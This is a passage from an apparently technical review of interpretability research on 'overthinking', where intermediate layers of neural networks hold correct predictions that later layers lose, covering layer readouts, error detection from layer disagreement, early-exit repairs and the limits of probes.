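| Model and example labels | Full model | Late layers removed | Only late heads removed | Only late MLPs removed |
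|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, wrong labels | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J, correct labels | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL, wrong labels | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL, correct labels | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, wrong labels | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, correct labels | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads helped as much as removing the entire late layers, while removing the late MLPs had almost no effect. This makes sense if the wrong labels cause errors through attention, since only attention can carry information from the examples to the position where the model answers. The effect is much weaker in the other two models. GPT2-XL gained 3 to 4 points, and GPT-NeoX's gain was smaller than its standard error.

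The late layers account for only part of the harm in GPT-J. With everything above layer 16 removed, accuracy with wrong labels was still 16 points lower than with correct ones, compared with 28 points in the full model, so more than half the gap was already present at layer 16.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers used a separate toy task, in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. They looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. If the prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", such a head attends to those three labels when the new word is "beet". They scored each head $h$ with

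$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the attention from the new input to the label of example $i$, and $K$ is the number of labels. With three equally common classes, a head that spreads 90% of its attention evenly over all the labels gets $0.3 - 0.6/2 = 0$. One that puts 60% on labels from the same class and 20% on the others gets $0.6 - 0.2/2 = 0.5$. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layer.

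The researchers set the output of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of all its heads, to zero. Averaged over the 14 datasets, this shrank the gap between correct and wrong examples by 38.9%, and accuracy with correct examples fell only slightly. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it. On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the average difference for random sets of five was −0.04.

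The heads were identified on a toy task but also affected results on 14 other datasets, which is strong evidence that they help cause the errors. They are only part of the cause, since removing them left about 61% of the gap. The researchers may have missed other components, or setting a head to zero may itself do damage by producing activations that later layers never normally receive. Removing the heads also helped less when only half the labels were wrong, shrinking the gap by 15% on average and widening it by 5% on Ethos, a hate speech dataset.

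Whether the final answers are errors depends on what the user wants. If every example labels positive reviews "negative", a model that continues the pattern is arguably following the prompt correctly. The researchers tested whether the meaning of the labels matters by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2, the film-review task. Accuracy still fell in later layers, but the early layers no longer did better than chance. So the correct early answers depended on what the label words mean, while later layers followed the pattern in the examples instead.

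The study reports accuracy by layer, not for single inputs, but its averages give a minimum for how often GPT-J was right at an intermediate layer and wrong at the output. Accuracy with wrong labels was 47.7% at layer 16 and 37.4% at the output, so at least 10.3% of inputs were right at layer 16 and wrong at the output. These inputs make up at least 16% of the model's errors. The true share of errors that were right at an earlier layer could be much higher, because some inputs also went from wrong to right and other layers may have been right where layer 16 was not.

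### Stable and unstable answers to exam questions

Misleading examples are an unusual cause of error. Rana gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same 3,000 ordinary questions from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in many subjects. This produced 9,000 trajectories, each with a margin at every one of the model's 28 or 32 layers.

Rana sorts the trajectories by whether the final answer is correct and whether the trajectory is stable near the end. According to the study's code repository, *Shape of Wisdom* by gut-puncture, the stability test covers the last eight layers and requires a margin of at least 0.3 in either direction. The last two columns below are calculated from Rana's counts.

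| Model | Correct, stable | Correct, unstable | Wrong, stable | Wrong, unstable | Accuracy of stable answers | Accuracy of unstable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 392 | 1,618 | 476 | 514 | 45% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 986 | 862 | 417 | 735 | 70% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 333 | 1,310 | 204 | 1,153 | 62% | 53% |
| All three | 1,711 | 3,790 | 1,097 | 2,402 | 61% | 61% |

Rana emphasises that unstable-correct is the largest group, with 42% of all trajectories, but the differences between models are at least as interesting. Across all three models combined, stable and unstable answers were equally accurate. In Llama and Mistral, however, stable answers were more likely to be right than unstable ones. In Qwen they were much more likely to be wrong, and more than half of the answers that Qwen had settled eight layers before the end were errors.

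The "wrong, unstable" count can include answers that were never correct and leave out correct answers that were lost earlier. A margin that stays at −0.1 through the last eight layers is unstable under the rule, although the correct option never leads. A stable wrong answer may have been correct at layer 15, before the eight-layer window begins. The counts do limit how many errors can be late-switch errors. If "near the end" means the last eight layers, and a stable trajectory keeps the same leading option throughout them, the 1,097 stable wrong answers can't be late-switch errors, so at most 69% of the 3,499 errors can be.

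Rana also deleted pieces of the question text and ran the models again. Deleting text marked as evidence lowered the correct option's margin by 2.92 on average, and deleting text marked as a distractor raised it by 2.18. Shuffling the marks reduced the contrast between the two from 5.09 to 0.48. Whether this is good evidence that particular words push the answer one way or the other depends on how the marks were assigned, which Rana doesn't explain. If the marks came from the measured effects, the contrast would be guaranteed, and shuffling would not reveal the problem. The 79 pieces marked as neutral had a mean and a median effect of exactly 0.00, which is some reason to suspect that the marks were assigned this way.

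For a subset of 600 questions per model, Rana recorded how far the attention heads and the MLP moved the margin at each layer. In stable-correct trajectories, attention pushed towards the correct option on average and the MLPs pushed away from it. In stable-wrong trajectories, both pushed away. Rana then calculated how the final margin would change if a failing trajectory had the late contributions of a stable-correct one. Swapping in the MLP contributions raised the margin by 4.74 on average, compared with 1.18 for the attention contributions. Rana calculated these changes from stored numbers without rerunning the models, so they are weaker evidence than the results of removing heads in GPT-J.

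### Lost and unfinished answers in code prediction

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, come closest to distinguishing overthinking from never-correct errors. Their models read a short Python program and predict the value of a variable, which is always a single digit. The study uses 24,300 programs in six families of tasks, and its main results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers.

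They read each layer in two ways. The first is a linear probe with eleven classes, the ten digits plus a class for "none of these". The second, context-stripped decoding, tests whether the model's own remaining layers can get the answer out of the vector at the last position:

1. Run the full prompt, which contains the program and the question, and save the last position's vector at layer $\ell$.
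2. Run a second prompt that contains only the question.
3. At layer $\ell$ of this second run, replace the last position's vector with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and subtract the scores that the second prompt produces without the replacement.

The subtraction is necessary because the bare question strongly favours the digit 1. Chen and colleagues also checked the method by leaving the program in place and blocking attention to it above layer $\ell$. The resulting accuracy curves were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.98.

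The probe was typically right well before the second method. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average delay between the first correct probe and the first layer where both readouts were correct was 10.7 layers. Chen and colleagues sort the trajectories by whether such a layer exists:

- **Resolved:** both readouts are correct at the same layer, and so is the final answer.
- **Overprocessed:** both readouts are correct at the same layer, but the final answer is wrong.
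- **Misresolved:** the readouts are never correct together, and the late layers favour one wrong digit.
- **Unresolved:** the readouts are never correct together, and the late layers favour no digit strongly.

An overprocessed case is thus an overthinking error under a strict readout. Only the last column of the table, which is calculated from the published counts, includes the programs for which the probe was never right (0.1% to 5.9%, depending on the task).

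| Task | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved | Overprocessed, % of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% | about 60% |
| Arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% | about 50% |
| Choosing a branch | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% | about 59% |
| Nested function calls | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% | about 39% |
| Loop | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% | about 53% |
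| Same loop written out | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% | about 40% |

Overall, about 48% of the errors were overprocessed. Dividing the overprocessed cases by all cases that weren't resolved would give the wrong share, because 1,395 of the 7,605 misresolved and unresolved programs (18%) ended with the right answer. In the easiest task 41% did, so the absence of a jointly correct layer doesn't mean that the model failed to work out the answer.

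Making the two tasks harder led to different kinds of failure in each, which final accuracy alone would not reveal. When arithmetic programs went from two steps to four, overprocessed cases rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. When function calls went from one level of nesting to three, the increase was mostly in unresolved cases, which rose from 19.1% to 57.4%. In both tasks, the probe could first decode the answer at about the same depth as in the easier version.

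Chen and colleagues tested the categories by reusing earlier activations. For overprocessed programs, they took the vector from the first jointly correct layer and blended it into a later layer of the same run. This restored the right answer in 47.8% of cases at the nearest later layer tested. For unresolved programs, they inserted the vector from the first layer where the probe was right into the last few layers, which gave the right answer in 22% to 38% of cases, depending on the task. The same treatment left 84% to 100% of resolved programs correct. So in many of the failures, the model could still use the answer in the earlier vector. However, choosing that vector requires knowing the right answer.

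The study also located one cause in a specific component. A loop and the same loop written out line by line compute the same thing, but the model does worse on the written-out version. For programs that update two variables together, the two versions had nearly the same activations up to layer 21. Chen and colleagues copied the MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26 from the loop version into the written-out version, with these results:

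| What they copied into the written-out version | Share of the gap in the right answer's score that it closed | Wrong outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs from the matching loop | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| MLP output from a random program | 29.5% | 0 |
| Attention output at layer 26 from the matching loop | 10.9% | 0 |

Here the late MLPs matter most, whereas in GPT-J the late attention heads did. The tasks explain at least part of the difference. In GPT-J, the harmful information was in other parts of the prompt, and the heads had to retrieve it. In the written-out programs, the answer was already present at the last position, and the late MLPs failed to strengthen it. But each result comes from one model in one setting, and Chen and colleagues report that the component responsible for such late changes varies between model families.

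Two features of the method may inflate the number of overprocessed cases. First, context-stripped decoding at the last layer produces exactly the model's output scores minus the bias from the bare question. If that bias toward the digit 1 makes the final answer wrong, the last layer can still count as correct, and the program is classed as overprocessed although no later layer lost the correct answer. Second, the two readouts will sometimes both be correct by chance, since there are only ten possible digits and 28 layers in which they can match. Chen and colleagues report that their main findings hold when the readouts have to be correct for two or three consecutive layers, which reduces this second problem.

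### Wrong middle layers and correct outputs

The late layers in these studies replace correct answers with wrong ones, but they also produce correct answers. Deng tested 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 278 pairs of prompts that reverse a value, a negation or a permission. The models' final answers were at least 97% accurate. But in the middle layers, the difference between the two prompts often pointed the wrong way until the late layers corrected it. Deng calls this the wrong-dip and measures it as the largest movement away from the final answer between 25% and 90% of the network's depth.

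The size of the dip depends heavily on the readout. For Llama-3-8B, the logit lens gave a dip of 0.72. Deng also copied the middle-layer vector into a neutral prompt and measured which answer the model then produced, which gave a dip of only 0.023. Comparing the two model families with the logit lens alone would therefore greatly overstate how often Llama's middle layers are wrong. The tuned lens understated the dip when Deng trained it on the same kind of prompts, but the dip returned with a lens trained on general text. The first lens had probably learned to predict the late correction, because tuned lenses are trained to match the final output.

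Some of the dip remains with the stricter method, particularly in the larger Qwen2.5 models, where copying the middle-layer vector pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Deng then tested whether the late layers really make the correction by removing the contribution of the last 15% of layers. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 98% to 95%, but the changed answers were concentrated where the dip had been large:

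| Model and task | Answers changed, third of pairs with the largest dips | Answers changed, third with the smallest dips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, negation and similar | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, who did what to whom | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0% |

Deng found the same pattern after compressing the late layers of smaller Qwen models. Answers were three to seven times as likely to change for pairs with large dips. When Deng instead stored all the weights at lower precision, the dip did not predict which answers changed.

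A model can reach the right answer without first predicting a wrong one in its middle layers. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with an added penalty on wrong answers in those layers. The model reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, and its mid-layer dip was 67% smaller than before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100% accuracy but made the dip 2.8 times as large. Two versions of a model can thus give the same answers but have very different intermediate predictions.

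Nearly all of the model's final answers in Deng's study are correct, so the study does not give the share of errors for which an earlier layer had the correct answer. Its results make early exit look riskier than the GPT-J results suggest, because the late layers that spread wrong labels from a misleading prompt are in the same part of the network as those that process a negation correctly.

### Choosing an option and naming its letter

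To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model has to favour the right option, such as "Paris", and then connect it with its letter, such as C. A readout that compares A, B, C and D measures only the second step. If a layer already favours "Paris" but C gains its lead only four layers later, the letter readings in between may well be wrong. If the model never makes the connection, the result can look like a never-correct error even though the model favoured the right option all along.

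Deng used 96 pairs of short scenarios, each with two lettered options, to measure how large this gap can be. When the models wrote their answers freely and Deng extracted the letter, Llama-3-8B was right on 54.2% of the pairs and Qwen2.5-7B on 68.8%. Deng then gave the models the text of each option and calculated the probability they assigned to it. By this measure, Llama was right on 85.4% and Qwen on 71.9%. So for at least 31% of the pairs, Llama favoured the right option but did not give the right letters.

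Part of Llama's improvement may instead come from Deng's comparison of option probabilities across the two scenarios of a pair, which cancels any constant preference for one option. A model that leans towards A in every scenario benefits from this correction even if it connects letters and options correctly.

The choice of readout also changed what the middle layers appeared to contain. The dip was about five times as large when Deng compared the option texts instead of the letters. In the letter comparison, damaging the late layers mostly changed answers on pairs that had small dips in the text comparison, the reverse of the usual pattern. Deng concludes that letter errors are a separate kind of failure that has little to do with the late correction.

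Reordering the options can show, for a single question, whether a layer has picked out an answer or only a letter. If it has picked out "Paris", the letter it ranks highest should change when that option moves. If it ranks C highest in every order, it is favoring the letter. This problem doesn't arise for the digits in the code study or for labels such as "positive", because the token the model has to produce is itself the answer.

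### Shares of errors with an earlier correct reading

None of the four studies was designed to count how many wrong final answers followed a correct prediction at an earlier layer. The table gives the figures that can be calculated from their results, along with Huang and colleagues' figure for RoBERTa-Large.

| Study | Inputs | Standard for "correct earlier" | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
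| *Overthinking the Truth*, GPT-J | 14 classification tasks, wrong labels in the prompt | Logit lens at layer 16, calibrated | At least 16% |
| Huang and colleagues, RoBERTa-Large | SST-2, possibly with other tasks | Logit lens at any earlier layer | 90.66% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Short programs, ten digits | Linear probe at any layer | About 96% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | The same programs | Probe and context-stripped decoding at the same layer | About 48% |
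| Rana, three models | MMLU, four options | Not counted | – |
| Deng, 17 models | Pairs of prompts with reversed answers | Not counted | – |

The two rows for the code study cover the same model, programs and errors, and differ only in the readout. The share is 96% with the probe alone and 48% when the model's own remaining layers must produce the digit. The 96% means very little, because guessing independently among ten digits at each of 28 layers would be right at least once in 95% of cases. RoBERTa's 90.66% has the same weakness. The 48% is more informative because its standard is stricter, but for the same reason it can't be compared with a count from the logit lens.

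GPT-J's 16% is low mainly because it is a minimum based on the accuracy at one layer. A count over all its layers would be higher. But that count would still come from prompts that the researchers designed to mislead the model after its early layers had got the answer right, so it couldn't be used as an estimate for exam questions or programs, where the model may not know the answer.

For exam questions, the missing count is the number of wrong answers whose margin was positive at some earlier layer. It would be easy to compute from gut-puncture's published results, which list the margin for every question at every layer. All three models answered the same 3,000 questions under the same readout, so their shares of such answers would at least be comparable.

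## Whether disagreement between layers predicts or repairs errors

All the counts so far rely on the true label, which is unavailable when a classifier is used on new inputs. Disagreement between layers could still help identify outputs that are probably wrong, or an earlier layer's prediction to use instead.

The six invented images show that predicting errors and repairing them are separate tasks. In image E, the predicted class keeps changing across layers, which is good reason to distrust the output, but no earlier reading is correct, so none can repair it. In image D, almost every reading agrees with the wrong output, so disagreement helps little with either task. In image A, the early readings disagree with the output even though it is correct.

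### The confusion score

Kaya and colleagues measure disagreement with a confusion score. Let $\hat{p}_i$ be the class probabilities from internal classifier $i$ and $\hat{p}_{final}$ those of the final output. The score is

$$\mathrm{confusion}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{p}_{final}(x) - \hat{p}_i(x) \rVert_1.$$

The L1 distance inside the sum adds up the absolute differences in probability over all classes. It is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 2 when no class has a nonzero probability in both.

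The table shows two invented photographs from a network with three internal classifiers. The probabilities are for "dog", "cat" and "fox", in that order.

| Reading | First photograph | Distance | Second photograph | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 |
| Final | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | – | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | – |
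| Confusion score | | 2.0 | | 0.6 |

The network labels both photographs "dog" with 70% confidence, so confidence can't distinguish them. The first photograph has a higher confusion score because two classifiers favoured "cat". Kaya and colleagues then normalise each score by subtracting the average score of the training images and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. If the average were 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.5, the normalised scores would be 2.0 and −0.8.

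The score also rises when the readings agree on the class but differ in confidence. If the final output gives "dog" 100% and a classifier gives it 50%, with 25% for each of the other two classes, the distance is 1.0. The first reading in the table has the same distance, although it favoured a different class.

For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the normalised confusion score averaged −0.29 for correct outputs and 0.71 for wrong ones, a difference of one standard deviation. Final confidence averaged 0.93 for correct outputs and 0.71 for wrong ones, a difference of less than one standard deviation. Measured against the average correct output, far fewer errors looked safe by confusion score than by confidence. Of the 4,135 errors, 228 (5.5%) had a lower confusion score than that average, while 980 (24%) had higher confidence.

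However, the comparison probably favours the confusion score unfairly. Confidence can't exceed 1, so with an average of 0.93, most correct outputs are probably above the average and a minority are far below it. A cutoff at 0.93 would then flag relatively few correct outputs. If confusion scores are spread more evenly, a cutoff at their average flags about half of the correct outputs, and a test that raises more false alarms tends to miss fewer errors. A fair comparison would set the two cutoffs to give the same number of false alarms.

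### Tests against the network's own confidence

DeChant, Han and Lipson (2019), in *Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks from Final and Intermediate Layer Outputs*, trained a network to predict whether another network would be right, using either that network's final output or the output of one of its intermediate layers. The predictions were correct 65% to 85% of the time across a range of tasks and networks.

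How good the judge's accuracy is depends on how often the first network is right. If the first network is right on 80% of inputs, a judge that always answers "correct" also scores 80%. The experiment also used one layer at a time, so it shows that a single layer can contain information about errors but doesn't test whether disagreement between layers does.

The AUROC avoids the base-rate problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct output, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Final confidence does well by this measure. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.876 for it on frozen convolutional networks.

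That study measured whether predictions stay consistent when the input is slightly altered, not whether layers agree. Still, its results suggest that any measure of instability may be related to errors and yet add little once the confidence is known. One of its consistency scores reached 0.700 on its own, but fell to 0.508, no better than guessing, among outputs with at least 90% confidence.

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, made the most extensive comparison between layer trajectories and confidence. They tested nine language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of 10,000 four-option questions. They followed the vectors that the MLPs add at the answer position, rather than reading a class at each layer, and described the path with eleven geometric features. One feature measures how strongly a layer's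 update points against the total update. They then used these features and the final confidence in a logistic regression to predict whether the answer is wrong.

Their measure, the AURC, ranks the answers from most to least trusted, computes the error rate for the top answer, the top two and so on, and averages these rates. Suppose one of four answers is wrong. If it is ranked last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06. If it is ranked third, they are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.15. A lower AURC is better, and a random ranking gives an AURC equal, on average, to the model's error rate. The table shows some of the results, multiplied by 100.

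| Model and questions | Confidence | Path features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 50.51 | 30.22 | 28.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluSum (summaries) | 42.19 | 21.77 | 21.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 11.09 | 11.54 | 10.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 3.85 | 4.46 | 3.58 |

The combined method beat confidence in 41 of the 45 model-dataset pairs, and the path features alone did so in 35. The gains were largest where confidence performed worst. On CosmosQA, where confidence worked well, the combined method changed the AURC by less than one point in either direction.

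Some of the gain may come from training a classifier rather than from the path features. The logistic regression learned from thousands of labelled errors, while the confidence score involved no fitting. If a model favours the letter A whatever the question, its confidence will be misleading. A small classifier fitted to the four final probabilities might correct for that without any information from earlier layers. Eusebi and colleagues did not include this baseline, but they did compare their method with a classifier trained on the full activations of all layers. The path features matched or beat that classifier in 24 of the 45 pairings.

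The path of an error through the layers also varies. In one pair of answers that Qwen2.5-14B gave with about 97% confidence, the wrong answer moved towards its final direction early and the right one did not. But in a regression for the same model on HaluSum, earlier alignment in the middle layers was associated with fewer errors. A detector fitted to one task may therefore fail on another. In preliminary tests on a dataset left out of the fitting, the method detected errors better than confidence did in only some cases.

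Detectors that rely on disagreement between layers have particular trouble with errors that appear early and persist. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that when an early layer's prediction for a film review had high confidence in the wrong class, later predictions rarely returned to the true class. The predictions for such a review vary little across layers, so its confusion score would be low.

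Bajpai and Hanawal therefore used the average probability of the true class over all layers, rather than variation between layers, to decide which training examples were hard. They then trained a small classifier at each layer to recognise the hard examples. The model passes any input flagged as hard to an expert, and they assume the expert knows the right answer. They report a 50% lower risk of a wrong prediction, but they measure this risk only on the inputs that the model answers itself, so it partly depends on how many inputs the model passes on.

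### Stopping at a confident early prediction

Detecting an error doesn't show which class to choose instead. Kaya and colleagues tried to recover correct predictions lost in later layers by using confidence-based early exit. The network stops at the first internal classifier whose top-class probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If neither the internal classifiers nor the final output exceed it, the method uses the most confident prediction among them.

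With the best threshold, early exit raised the accuracy of the frozen VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet from 58.6% to 60.4%. The network's cumulative accuracy, which requires the true label to pick the layer, was 75%, so early exit gained 1.8 of about 16 possible percentage points. Averaged over the four networks, it achieved about a tenth or less of the possible gain on each dataset. This table shows the changes in percentage points.

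| Dataset | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | Wide ResNet | MobileNet | Average | Average with a perfect choice of layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +4 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 | +13 |
| Tiny ImageNet | +1.8 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +14 |

The paper also mentions a gain of "up to 8%", which seems to be the relative increase in VGG-16's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, from 58.6% to 63.4% (4.8 points). This gain comes from training the network jointly with its internal classifiers. That produces a different network, so most of the gain can't count as a repair of the original network's errors.

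Early exit recovers so little because intermediate layers have low confidence in the correct predictions that the final layer gets wrong. Their average confidence in these predictions is about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a typical prediction of this kind doesn't trigger an exit, and the network usually returns the wrong final output, which has an average confidence of 0.71. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch more of these correct predictions, but it would also accept many wrong early predictions on images that the full network gets right.

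A gain in accuracy is the number of repaired errors minus the number of new ones, as a share of all images. VGG-16's gain of 1.8 points is a net 180 of the 10,000 test images, which could come from 200 repairs and 20 new errors or from 600 repairs and 420 new errors. Replacing the output with an earlier layer's prediction helps only if the earlier prediction is right more often on the images where the two differ, so it is not enough that some layer predicts the true class.

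Early exit worked much better on the network with a planted trigger. With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy on the marked images rose from 12% to 84%, and the share assigned to the attacker's class fell from 98% to 17%. Most of these images evidently received a confident, correct prediction before the mark changed it, whereas most natural overthinking errors have no such early prediction.

### Stopping when the prediction no longer changes

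Another rule is to stop once several consecutive probes agree. *When Do Models Actually Decide?* tested this on frozen ImageNet networks, stopping when three consecutive probes predicted the same class. It also tested stopping at 95% confidence.

| Network | Full network | Stop when stable | Stop at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 37.49% | – |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 34.68% | 73.65% |
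| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 32.94% | 75.15% |

Stopping inference once the prediction stabilized cut ResNet-50's time per batch or image from 49.46 to 28.73 milliseconds but more than halved its accuracy. Predictions for more than half of the images had settled by the seventh of the twelve probes, and nearly all of the predictions settled at that point were wrong.

The experiment with the confidence rule was hardly a test of early exit, although the rule looks much safer. ResNet-50 still took 49.13 milliseconds, so few images can have stopped early. The accuracies of 73.65% and 75.15% also match those of the last probe in the two networks, about 73.7% and 75.2%. The accuracy lost relative to the full network therefore probably comes from replacing its final classifier with a probe.

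*When Do Models Actually Decide?* trained its probes with label smoothing, which may explain why they so rarely reached 95% confidence. The smoothing set the target probability for the right class at about 90% instead of 100%, so the probes were trained towards a confidence below the threshold.

Agreement is a much better stopping rule when the early classifiers are accurate. In *BEEM*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) ran the language model ALBERT with PABEE, an older method that stops when successive classifiers agree. On five text classification tasks, accuracy was only 0.1 to 0.7 points below the full model's. The collapse in the ResNets was therefore due more to their weak early probes than to the stability rule. But PABEE didn't correct more errors than it introduced either.

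### Combining and contrasting layers

Using several readings together can avoid relying on one weak prediction. BEEM adds up confidence for as long as neighbouring classifiers agree. If classifier $i$ has weight $w_i$ and confidence $C_i$, the running score is

$$S_i = \begin{cases} S_{i-1} + w_i C_i & \text{if } \hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_{i-1}, \\ w_i C_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the model stops when $S_i$ reaches a threshold. Suppose the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.3. Readings of "positive" at 60% and 70% give scores of 0.06 and 0.20. If the third reading is "positive" at 50%, the score reaches 0.35 and the model stops. If it is "negative" at 50%, the score falls back to 0.15 and the model continues.

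With weights based on each classifier's accuracy on validation data, BEEM changed ALBERT's accuracy on the test sets by −0.3 to +0.6 points and made it about twice as fast. The larger ALBERT gained 1.8 points on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Bajpai and Hanawal note that results on this small dataset vary a lot, so they report the median of five runs. They trained the classifiers jointly with the model, so some of the gain may come from that training rather than from combining the classifiers' predictions. The gains are similar in size to those from voting between ALBERT's classifiers, and to the one point that RAEE added for RoBERTa-Large on SST-2.

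DoLa, a method for language models, subtracts an earlier layer's scores from the final ones, which favours answers that gained support late. It is based on the assumption that the later layers contribute the most reliable knowledge, whereas early exit is based on the assumption that they introduced the error. Neither assumption holds for every input. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) cites a test in which DoLa lowered Mistral-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 53.8 to 42.9.

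TRACE instead chooses a correction for each question. It scores every candidate answer at every layer with the logit lens, using one forward pass per candidate. If the candidates' ranking changes in complex ways between layers, TRACE finds the layer with the clearest winner. It measures clarity as the top answer's lead divided by the remaining uncertainty. That layer's top answer replaces the final one only if a middle layer had a much clearer winner than the last layer and the last layer was sufficiently uncertain. If the ranking changes in simpler ways, TRACE either mixes the final scores with a summary of other layers or returns to an early layer.

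Ranade reports gains for all 45 combinations of 15 models and three benchmarks. The models ranked the true answer first on a larger share of questions, with an average gain of 12.26 points and a maximum of 47.20. These gains are much larger than the others from frozen networks and need independent confirmation.

TRACE's results also need a check for shortcuts. One of Ranade's examples asks where Vestfold was born. The truthful answer is "Vestfold", but the model's final answer is "born in Oslo". The early layers favour "Vestfold", but they may just be repeating the word from the question. One check would be to replace each question with an unrelated one. If TRACE still preferred the true answers, features of the answers themselves would explain part of the gain.

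### What a repaired error reveals about its cause

If an earlier layer's prediction is correct when the final output is wrong, a readout could obtain the true class from that layer for that input. This doesn't show that the later layers caused the error by discarding evidence. A separately trained network also corrects many of the original network's errors, even though it has no access to the original network's early layers. Gains from voting may likewise come from averaging out unrelated mistakes.

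With two classes, switching a wrong output to the other class corrects it even if no layer predicted the true class. Suppose a detector flags 100 film reviews, and the model's output is wrong for 60 of them. Switching all 100 repairs 60 errors and creates 40, a net gain of 20. Four of the five tasks in the ALBERT experiments have two classes, so better accuracy on those four is weak evidence that the early layers had predicted the true class.

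Repairing an error by exiting early also bypasses all later layers, so it can narrow down where the harmful change happened but not what it was. On the images with a planted trigger, stopping early restored most of the correct predictions, but it would have done the same if the later layers had responded to the background or been damaged.

Repairs that change less of the network are more informative. Chen and colleagues copied an earlier activation into a later layer and showed that the remaining layers could still use it. Removing five attention heads from GPT-J showed that those heads were part of the cause of its errors.

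A failed repair doesn't mean that every layer misclassified the image. For each of VGG-16's overthinking errors, at least one internal classifier had predicted the true class, but early exit left most of these errors in place because it couldn't identify which layer was correct.

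## Whether an intermediate prediction is part of the network's reasoning

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog", although a readout at layer 8 predicted "cat". It is tempting to say that the network thought it was a cat and then changed its mind. That explanation assumes four things:

1. The activations at layer 8 contain information that distinguishes this cat from a dog.
2. The later layers use that information too, and not just the readout.
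3. The readout interprets the activations in the same way as the later layers.
4. Other reasonable ways of analysing the network would also find "cat" at layer 8.

Information is decodable if some readout can extract it, and used if changing it would change the network's output scores. A match between an intermediate prediction and the true label is weak evidence that information about the label is decodable, because the match can occur by chance, and it is not evidence that the network used that information. Explaining the error requires information that the network used.

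### Information that only the probe uses

Probes can classify images even from an untrained network. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before they trained it, when its weights were still random. The random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Since the network hadn't yet been trained on any labelled digits, only the probes had learned to match images to digits.

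Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They used ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might be tag 12 wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

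| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

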